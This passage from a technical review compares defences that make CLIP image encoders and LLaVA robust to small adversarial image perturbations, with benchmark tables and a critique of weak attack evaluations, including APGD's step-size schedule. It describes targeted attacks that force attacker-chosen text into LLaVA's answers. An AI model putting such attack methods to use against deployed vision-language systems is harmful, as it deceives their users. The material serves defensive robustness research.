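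They then tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, measuring robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset with two forms of APGD. A stronger attack might lower the robust accuracy figures. The superscripts in the table give the training budget, so FARE⁴ is FARE trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others at 2/255 | 13 others at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
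| CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At a training budget of 2/255, FARE's clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets is 7 points higher than TeCoA's, but TeCoA is 6.5 points more robust against 4/255 attacks. These results could be two points on the same trade-off, so it is more informative to compare FARE⁴ with TeCoA², which have similar clean accuracies. FARE⁴ is 1.1 points better on clean images, 2.3 points better at 2/255 and 5.4 points better at 4/255. Therefore, at least part of TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy on these datasets was not needed for its robustness.

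### Why ImageNet accuracy can rise

TeCoA² is 5.3 points more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images but 13.1 points less accurate on the other datasets. The ImageNet gain comes from training on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images, which the original CLIP did not do, rather than from better object recognition in general. At 2/255, the labels add more ImageNet accuracy than adversarial training removes. At 4/255, the two effects nearly cancel, and clean ImageNet accuracy is only 0.3 points above CLIP's.

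FARE uses the same images without their labels. Its ImageNet accuracy falls by 0.7 points at 2/255 and by 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect if labels explain the rise. As with Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, measuring how much ImageNet accuracy is lost to robustness would require a comparison with a CLIP fine-tuned on the same labelled images without attacks.

Clean accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, for ten epochs with two PGD steps at 1/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested it, it reached 54.6% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 62.2% for the original CLIP of the same size. Schlarmann and colleagues then retrained the encoder with the same loss and perturbation budget, but with ten PGD steps, two epochs and a different optimiser, and it reached 70.3%. Depending on the recipe, the same method can therefore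 seem to lower or raise ImageNet accuracy by about 8 points. On the other datasets, the new recipe raised clean accuracy by only 2.8 points and left robust accuracy at 1/255 unchanged. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used the newer recipe for its TeCoA baseline, so TeCoA figures from different papers may describe quite different encoders.

### Some tasks lose far more than others

The average combines tasks with very different results. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the clean scores in the next table, which cover four image classification datasets and three tests of LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA tests used the fine-tuned encoders without retraining the rest of the model.

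| Task | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten common objects) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 63.8 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 74.5 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 37.1 | 24.1 | 31.9 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
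| POPE (is an object present?) | 84.5 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

On STL-10, where the classes are as different as ships and dogs, every encoder stays above 93%. On Cars, where the classes are models of car, TeCoA⁴ drops 40 points, more than half of CLIP's accuracy. Telling similar classes apart often depends on small visual details, which are also the easiest for an attacker to change, so even an ideal method might lose some accuracy. But FARE⁴, trained with the same budget, drops only 14 points on Cars and is slightly more robust there. Most of TeCoA's drop on this dataset therefore comes from its loss function.

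EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, is the exception. FARE² loses 37 points there, about as much as TeCoA², and FARE⁴ does worse than TeCoA⁴. This is probably because FARE preserves the original embedding only on images similar to those it trains on, and it trains on ImageNet, which consists mostly of everyday photographs. EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of the total clean accuracy that FARE² loses across the 13 datasets. On the other twelve, the average loss is 3.3 points for FARE² and 11.0 for TeCoA². Users who work with ordinary photographs can therefore expect a smaller loss than the 13-dataset average, while those who work with satellite images might lose most of the encoder's value. The average also includes PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which even the original CLIP does little better than guessing, so there was almost no accuracy to lose.

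Among the LLaVA tests, scores fall most on reading text. FARE² loses 14% of the original TextVQA score and TeCoA² loses 35%, compared with 4% and 10% on the general questions of VQAv2. Reading text again seems to depend on fine detail, since letters are small and changing a few strokes changes the word.

Using a larger language model did not make up for the clean performance lost by fine-tuning the encoder. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, FARE² lowered the TextVQA score from 39.1 to 33.8, almost the same drop as with the 7-billion-parameter version used for the table. Schlarmann and colleagues measured only clean performance on the larger model because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

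POPE is a hallucination benchmark that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image, but its F1 score also falls when a model misses an object that is there. In one of Schlarmann and colleagues' examples, LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder answers "no" when asked about people who are clearly visible. The decline from 84.5 to 72.2 for TeCoA⁴ therefore reflects both invented and missed objects. On illustrated science questions, where the text supplies much of the information, scores fell less, from 64.5% with CLIP to 63.4% with FARE² and 59.9% with TeCoA⁴.

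### The training budget sets the exchange

The simplest way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy is to change the budget used in training. Moving from FARE² to FARE⁴ lowers average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 5.9 points, but raises robust accuracy by 2.8 points at 2/255 and by 11.9 points at 4/255. For TeCoA, the same step lowers clean accuracy by 5.8 points and raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by only 4.9 points, while robust accuracy at 2/255 falls by 1.3 points.

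The smaller ViT-B/32 encoder shows the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness over a wider range. The figures below are Schlarmann and colleagues' averages for FARE over the same 13 datasets.

| Training budget | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| 4/255 | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only 3.6 points but gives almost no protection against 4/255 attacks. Training at 4/255 lowers it by 15.5 points on this encoder, compared with 12.0 for FARE⁴ on the larger ViT-L/14. This difference is consistent with the capacity explanation, but two encoders are too few to establish that larger models lose less.

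The right budget depends on which attacks the user is worried about. In LLaVA, a targeted attack at 4/255 forced the attacker's text into the answer in 3 of 150 attempts with FARE², and never with FARE⁴. For someone worried only about targeted attacks, moving from FARE² to FARE⁴ adds little protection and lowers clean CIDEr on COCO by 7.5 points. The larger budget is easier to justify for untargeted attacks, because at 4/255 FARE⁴ still scores 40.9, compared with 31.0 for FARE².

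The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also moves a model along the trade-off, as the budget does. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255, a tenfold increase in the learning rate raised ImageNet robust accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Robust accuracy on those datasets rose by only 1.9 points at 4/255 and fell slightly at 2/255, so the larger updates mostly improved robustness on the dataset used for fine-tuning. This supports the view that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from altering a pretrained model.

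### Other changes to the loss

FARE ties the new encoder to the old one through its vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, do so through its predictions, a distinction also drawn in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

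$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha L_{\text{general}}+\beta L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term added to the TeCoA loss penalises differences between the class probabilities that the new encoder and the frozen original give for the same attacked image. The second penalises differences between the new encoder's probabilities for the attacked image and the clean one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at a budget of 1/255 and averaged results over 16 datasets. TeCoA alone gave 47.0% clean and 27.0% robust accuracy. Adding the first term raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%, bringing clean accuracy to within 2 points of the original CLIP's 60.0%. Adding the second term as well raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

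Wang and colleagues also found that clean accuracy hardly changed on the datasets they sampled when they raised the budget for PMG-AFT from 1/255 to 4/255 in both training and testing. This conflicts with the results for FARE. PMG-AFT keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, which may have limited the loss of accuracy, but they did not test this explanation.

PMG-AFT still depends on the class texts of its training set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet beat the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, and took this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the dataset. In support, it reports that robust accuracy at 1/255 was 39.4% on ImageNet but only 3.0% on ImageNet-A, which has the same kinds of object. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because they are hard to classify.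 Robust accuracy was 41.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and cartoons.

Sim-CLIP, from Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. If R_c is the vector for the clean image and R_p the vector for the attacked one, the loss is

$$L=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

Here sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the vector in brackets as a constant. Both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so without the stop-gradient the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector. As written, the loss does not include the frozen original encoder. It also does not constrain the length of the vectors, which was one of the two complaints about TeCoA.

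Hossain and Imteaj nevertheless report that Sim-CLIP captions clean images better than FARE. With LLaVA on COCO, Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 scored 125.6, FARE² 123.5 and the original CLIP 121.9. If these results are right, vector length matters less than Schlarmann and colleagues supposed. But the robust scores suggest that the Sim-CLIP paper used a much weaker attack than the FARE paper did. Under attack at 2/255, FARE² scores 105.2 in the Sim-CLIP paper and 53.6 in the FARE paper. The Sim-CLIP figures are therefore only useful for ranking encoders within that paper.

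### How later comparisons changed the ranking

Some of these results changed when another group ran the methods. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and tested it on 15 other datasets with 100 steps of PGD. Their method, SAFT-L, builds on TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that guides training with text-based attention, and replaces the single text for each class with several descriptions written by a language model.

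| Method | Clean | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4% | 27.5% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% |
| SAFT-L | 55.3% | 35.4% |

Wang and colleagues found that PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was almost 9 points higher than TeCoA's, but in the later comparison it was lower. The two groups' learning rates differed by a factor of two, though nobody has shown that this explains the reversal. Both groups used Tiny-ImageNet, which *Quality Text, Robust Vision* describes as 100,000 images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Settings chosen for this dataset may not suit other data.

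The FARE entry also needs caution, because the version Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested may differ from the published method. They describe FARE as an extension of TeCoA, although the original FARE uses no labels. Their FARE encoder scores 77.5% on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, while the original CLIP scores 56.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests. A gain this large is hard to explain without labels.

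On ViT-L/14, SAFT-L's reported averages are 63.1% on clean images and 53.5% under attack at 1/255, compared with 61.9% and 43.5% for FARE. On three datasets, SAFT-L's robust accuracy is identical to its clean accuracy to two decimal places. Its 15 robust scores in the table also average 55.7%, not the reported 53.5%, so some entries are probably misprints. SAFT-L still leads on most of the datasets without this problem, which makes its advantage over this version of FARE credible, even if the exact margin is not.

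## Can more data or smaller changes to the model reduce the cost?

TeCoA and FARE fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on attacked ImageNet images for two epochs. The drop in clean accuracy that follows could come from using too little attacked data, changing too much of the encoder, or choosing a poor loss function. Some researchers therefore train on attacked images from the start. Others change only the first layers, or keep the short fine-tuning but change its texts, data or objective.

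### Pretraining on attacked images

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP-style image encoder called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the beginning. PGD first perturbs each batch of images so that they match the wrong captions, and the weights then change to restore the right pairing:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

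Here x is a batch of images, t their captions, θ the weights of the image encoder and L_con the usual CLIP loss. The text encoder learns from clean data first, then stays frozen. The images came from DataComp-1B, a public web dataset, and half of the captions were synthetic. TeCoA compares attacked images with 1,000 class texts, whereas captions from the web can describe almost anything. Wang, Xie and colleagues also added a loss that trains the model to write captions.

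Training ran in three stages to save computation. The encoder processed 5.12 billion images at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps each, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

This adds up to 5.76 billion images, counting repeats, about 2,250 times as many as in FARE's two epochs. The difference in computation is smaller because most of the images were tiny and the attacks were short. ΔCLIP needed about 1.9 trillion passes of a 14 by 14 pixel patch through the encoder, compared with about 7 billion for FARE, a ratio of roughly 260. Each pass also takes more computation in ΔCLIP because its encoder, a ViT-H/14, is larger than FARE's ViT-L/14. The training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

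The table gives results for ImageNet and averages across nine other datasets. Robust accuracy was measured with two forms of APGD on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (336 pixels) | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
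| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On the nine datasets, ΔCLIP is as accurate as CLIP on clean images and more than twice as robust as FARE⁴. The most surprising result is on Cars, where ΔCLIP scores 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack, compared with 63.8% and 12.7% for FARE⁴. If this holds up, an encoder can tell similar cars apart without relying on details that a 4/255 attack can erase. The result needs to be replicated, though, because the same encoder lost 13.5 points under attack on pet breeds and 27.1 on CIFAR-10.

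More data did not help on every dataset. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP, and its accuracy under attack was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE⁴.

### What the comparison leaves open

ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned encoders in size, image resolution, captions, training data and amount of adversarial training. It differs from the ordinary CLIP in the table in all these ways except resolution, so the table does not show how much adversarial training reduced ΔCLIP's clean accuracy. Measuring that would require an undefended ViT-H/14 trained on the same images and captions, and Wang, Xie and colleagues did not compare ΔCLIP with one.

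Training data alone can change clean accuracy substantially. OpenCLIP, an undefended encoder trained on a different web dataset, scored 89.6% on Cars, while OpenAI's CLIP of the same size scored 77.9%. An undefended model trained on ΔCLIP's data might have had clearly higher clean accuracy than ΔCLIP, which would mean that making ΔCLIP robust lowered its clean accuracy.

Image resolution also matters, especially for reading text. LLaVA scored 42.7% on TextVQA with ΔCLIP and 37.0% with ordinary CLIP, but ΔCLIP used images of 336 by 336 pixels, while CLIP used 224 by 224. In another test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, both encoders used 336 by 336 images, and CLIP scored slightly higher, with 46.1% to ΔCLIP's 45.1%.

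Malik and colleagues removed some of these differences. They built LLaVA around several publicly available encoders from AdvXL, a project that also used CLIP-style adversarial pretraining on web-scale data. One of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as ordinary CLIP and FARE. They also retrained FARE at 336 by 336 pixels so that the resolutions matched.

Training a LLaVA for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so they first ran a lighter check. They trained a single linear layer to map each encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, then tested zero-shot classification under a PGD attack at 1/255. The large AdvXL encoders did well, while encoders trained only to classify ImageNet did poorly, and the LLaVA results later showed the same pattern. These encoders differ so much that we can't tell from this agreement whether the check could distinguish two encoders that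 perform similarly.

The next table gives the average captioning score (CIDEr) on two datasets and the average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, using 500 images from each. The attack is the strongest that Malik and colleagues used at 8/255. It is an ensemble that repeats APGD with several reference answers and higher numerical precision.

| LLaVA's vision encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
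|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on attacked ImageNet images | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Compared with ordinary CLIP, FARE⁴ loses 12.7 CIDEr points on clean captioning and AdvXLCLIP-L loses 4.2. Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scores more than three times as high as FARE⁴ on captioning and almost twice as high on question answering. Its advantage grows with the strength of the attack. Under a single run of APGD at 8/255, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 64.1 on captioning and FARE⁴ scored 39.0. The stronger ensemble cut AdvXLCLIP-L's score by a further third and FARE⁴'s by a further two thirds.

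Data and computation can explain this difference, but encoder size cannot. Malik and colleagues describe FARE as a plug-and-play baseline, an encoder that users can swap into an existing LLaVA model without retraining that model. If they tested it that way, part of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead comes from a language model that had learned to work with its encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L is clearly the better choice for someone choosing between finished encoders. But the comparison does not show that FARE's loss function is worse, because nobody has trained FARE on a comparable amount of data.

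Comparing two of the larger encoders gives better evidence about the effect of ImageNet fine-tuning. AdvXL-H was adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet after its web-scale pretraining, and AdvXLCLIP-H was not. AdvXLCLIP-H had the higher average captioning score, both on clean images (100.0 against 82.9) and under the strongest attack (44.2 against 32.9). Its clean TextVQA score was also higher, at 42.3% against 21.0%. The ImageNet stage therefore seems to have reduced both clean performance and robustness, which is hard to explain as a necessary trade-off between them. This fits the view that much of the loss in clean performance comes from fine-tuning a general encoder on a narrow dataset.

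Malik and colleagues conclude instead that scale is not enough unless pretraining pairs images with text. Their evidence is weak because the only encoder without text pretraining in their LLaVA tests, the ViT-B/16, is also much smaller and was trained only on ImageNet. Testing the claim would require a large encoder trained on attacked web images without captions.

### Adversarial training of the whole language model

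Swapping the encoder does not train the language model on attacked images. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to fix this by adversarially training LLaVA during instruction tuning, the stage in which it learns to answer questions about images, as did Malik and colleagues. Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps at 4/255 and updated the connecting layer and the language model, but normally left the encoder frozen.

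This failed badly with ordinary CLIP as the encoder. On clean images, the average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were zero under the strongest attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried it with ordinary CLIP and report that the model "completely crashed".

A likely reason is that an attack on ordinary CLIP removes the useful information about the picture from its vectors before they reach the language model. The language model can then lower its training loss only by relying less on the picture and more on guesses from the question, which also makes it worse on clean images. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that FARE can make ordinary CLIP robust by training the encoder directly.

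The same training raised robustness when AdvXLCLIP-L was the encoder. The table below again shows average scores, and the attack is the ensemble at 8/255.

| LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

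This is a reasonable trade-off for question answering, where the score rises by 4.3 points under attack and falls by 2.5 on clean images. Captioning gains only 1.9 points under attack and loses 4.0 on clean images, which is a poor trade-off. The captioning gain may also be partly noise, since the score under attack varied between 42.1 and 43.5 without a consistent trend when Malik and colleagues changed the number of PGD steps used in training.

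Wang, Xie and colleagues found larger gains with ΔCLIP. Training LLaVA against 8/255 attacks raised its VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. Training against 4/255 attacks lowered clean accuracy by one point but raised accuracy at 8/255 by 2.8 points. This stage takes little compute compared with pretraining. The 8/255 version took about a day and a half on 32 workstation GPUs.

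The two groups disagree about whether to keep updating the encoder at this stage. In Malik and colleagues' tests, updating it lowered the attacked captioning score from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated ΔCLIP at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model, and the model still became more robust. The small learning rate may have protected the encoder, but neither group tested this.

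The model trained at 8/255 also resisted targeted attacks at 16/255, twice its training budget. Attackers forced their text into its answer in 3.3% of attempts (2 out of 60), compared with 65.0% for LLaVA with FARE⁴. Some of the attack images against the adversarially trained models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, which suggests that small, meaningless changes to the image had mostly stopped working.

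### Changing only the first layers

If much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from altering a pretrained encoder, altering less of it should help. To find the part that has to change, Nie and colleagues replaced ordinary CLIP's modules with FARE's one after another, starting at the input, and measured robust accuracy at 4/255 as they went.

On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP scored 0%. Replacing the embedding layer, which turns each patch of pixels into a vector, raised the score to 55.0%. Also replacing the first block's attention module, where the patches first exchange information, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On Flowers, which FARE was not trained on, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

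Nie and colleagues also found that FARE's embedding layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine patterns than CLIP's does. FARE's first attention module produces almost the same output whatever the image. The cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its output for ordinary photographs averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 for CLIP.

Their defence, R-Adapt, imitates both properties and leaves CLIP's weights alone. It first blurs the image by weakening each pattern according to its frequency D, which is roughly the number of times it repeats across the image. It then mixes the output h of the first attention module with a fixed set of vectors A, called the anchor:

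$$\text{strength kept}=e^{-D^2/(2\cdot 40^2)}\qquad\qquad \hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

A pattern that repeats 10 times across the image keeps 97% of its strength, one that repeats 40 times keeps 61%, and the finest horizontal pattern in an image 224 pixels wide keeps 2%. The simplest way to get an anchor is to run a white image through CLIP and record the output of the first attention module. In the versions that take the anchor from a robust model, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so this module gives the same output for every image, and information about the picture reaches later layers only through the connection that bypasses it. The best version, R-Adapt⁺, learns its anchor from 2,000 attacked ImageNet images.

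Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ reached 67.0% accuracy on clean images and 57.2% under APGD at 4/255. A version with no training reached 66.2% and 48.4%. By comparison, ordinary CLIP scored 69.8% on clean images, and FARE scored 56.2% clean and 52.8% under attack. Taken at face value, these results would nearly remove the trade-off with almost no computation.

There are good reasons to doubt these results. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they computed the attacks through the blur and the anchor, and their scores suggest that they did not. In their PGD tests, the accuracy of FARE, which has neither addition, fell from 56.2% on clean images to 54.5% at 1/255 and 53.7% at 4/255, a loss of only 2.5 points at the largest budget. Schlarmann and colleagues found a loss of 28.7 points for FARE⁴ at 4/255, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports a loss of 29.0 points for a FARE encoder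 of the same size.

Attacks computed on ordinary CLIP and reused on the other models would produce this pattern. They would reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero and hardly affect FARE, just as adversarial images computed against undefended LLaVA did not harm LLaVA with a FARE encoder.

The blur results support the same conclusion. Adding only the blur to ordinary CLIP raised its score on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. But gradients pass easily through a blur, so an attacker who includes it will favour broad patterns, which it leaves almost intact. The network behind the blur is the same undefended one that fails at 1/255, so a white-box attack should still succeed on most images.

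The same doubt applies to the layer-replacement experiment. If its attacks were made for ordinary CLIP, replacing the embedding layer may only have made them less effective, and the rise to 55.0% would not measure robustness. The clean results do not depend on the attack, so the finding that FARE's deeper layers lower clean accuracy on unfamiliar datasets still stands. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with a new attack on each hybrid to find out whether the first layers alone can provide robustness. This weakens the earlier argument that some of the accuracy loss is avoidable, although the AdvXL comparison supports that argument independently.

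### Richer text and pretraining-style objectives

Fine-tuning is still much cheaper than pretraining, and several groups have tried to get more out of it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaces class names with captions of about 50 words, which a multimodal model writes for every ImageNet image. The method, QT-AFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

$$L=\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,L_{\text{caption}}(z,t)$$

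The caption term is CLIP's loss for matching the attacked images z with their captions t, and λ is 10. PGD maximises the whole sum, so it pushes each image away from its caption as well as from its original vector. Clean images have an average cosine similarity of 0.313 with their captions. FARE's attack lowers this to 0.157 and QT-AFT's lowers it to 0.091, so QT-AFT's encoder trains on images that have lost more of their meaning.

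The gains are modest but hold under AutoAttack at 4/255. On a ViT-B/16, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean and 25.8% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. On the larger ViT-L/14, clean accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.7%.

That fall comes from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset, where FARE scores 48.0% both with and without an attack, as would a model that always gave the same answer. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points under attack and 1.7 points on clean images.

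It is less clear which words in the captions matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy on the ViT-B/16 from 25.8% to 24.3%, which *Quality Text, Robust Vision* takes as evidence that descriptions of colour, shape and size help. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Using class names instead of captions gave 23.3%, so captions do provide some benefit.

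*Finetune Like You Pretrain* also drops ImageNet. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on a million image–text pairs from the web with the same contrastive loss used in pretraining. This resembles a very short version of ΔCLIP's training that starts from an encoder that is already pretrained. The full version of AdvFLYP also penalises changes in the image vectors and predictions. The table gives results for a ViT-B/32 on 14 datasets, with every method trained and attacked at 1/255.

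| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

The full version beats TeCoA by 4.4 points on clean images and 5.5 under AutoAttack. The penalty on image vectors by itself raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% without lowering its robust accuracy. Training on a version of ImageNet with machine-written captions also improved on earlier methods, but by less than training on the web data, which suggests that both the data and the loss contribute. The full version's advantage over TeCoA shrinks at larger attack budgets. At 4/255, robust accuracy was only 4.0% for the full version and 2.5% for TeCoA, so neither offers much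 protection.

AdvFLYP's lead over FARE in robustness is harder to judge, because all methods in this comparison trained with two PGD steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE with ten. Their own FARE encoder of the same size, also trained at 1/255, had a robust accuracy of 20.1% at 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 20.4% and 55.8% for the full version of AdvFLYP. The two groups averaged over different datasets, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a well-trained FARE might be about as robust as AdvFLYP and more accurate on clean images.

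The results for TGA-ZSR, which guides training with text-based attention, show that weak tests can overstate robustness. Under PGD it was more robust than every other method except the full version of AdvFLYP, but under AutoAttack it had almost no robustness left. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* trained its own version at 4/255 and also found it weak under AutoAttack, at 10.3% compared with 21.8% for TeCoA. SAFT-L builds on TGA-ZSR, and its lead in the comparison by Zhang, Huang and colleagues was measured under PGD, so that lead needs to be confirmed under AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

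### Preference optimisation

AdPO, a 2025 method, replaces the usual fine-tuning loss with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another. It trains the vision encoder so that the model is more likely to produce the correct output for a clean image and less likely to produce the output that an attack causes. The aim is for the training to protect clean performance directly.

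Malik and colleagues compared AdPO with FARE⁴ on COCO captions and VQAv2 questions. AdPO did better on clean and attacked images, but they judged both methods similarly limited under the ensemble attack at 4/255 and 8/255. They attribute this to the need to keep the encoder compatible with a language model built for ordinary CLIP. The amount of attacked training data could explain the result equally well, because AdPO and FARE both fine-tune only on ImageNet.

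## How strong must an attack be before a robustness score means anything?

Some defences score well on robustness largely because they were tested with a weak attack. TGA-ZSR, for example, lost almost all its measured robustness when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper estimate, but with a weak attack it can be so far above the true value that it is useless.

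Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured how much a single model's score changes when only the number of APGD steps is varied. They attacked OpenFlamingo, with its ordinary CLIP encoder, on 100 COCO images at 1/255.

| APGD steps | CIDEr under the untargeted attack | Success rate of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
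| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

On a larger sample of clean images the model scored 84.0, so an evaluator who stopped after one step would have thought this undefended model was fairly robust. Captions shuffled at random among the images score about 3, so 5,000 steps bring the model close to useless. After ten steps the untargeted attack had more than halved the score, while the targeted attack had not succeeded once. Targeted attacks need more steps because they count as successful only if the model writes the exact sentence.

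### How APGD chooses its step size

PGD moves each pixel by a fixed amount at every step. The attack keeps overshooting the best point if that amount is large, and can end at a poor solution near its start if it is very small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer achieved little. They designed APGD so that the evaluator has to choose only the number of steps.

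APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the attack returns to the best image it has found and continues from there. The checkpoints come at fractions p of the run, starting with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22:

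$$p_{j+1}=p_j+\max\{p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, it begins with a step size of 16/255. If the loss rises in only 12 of the first 22 steps, fewer than the required 17, the step size drops to 8/255. The attack therefore searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path.

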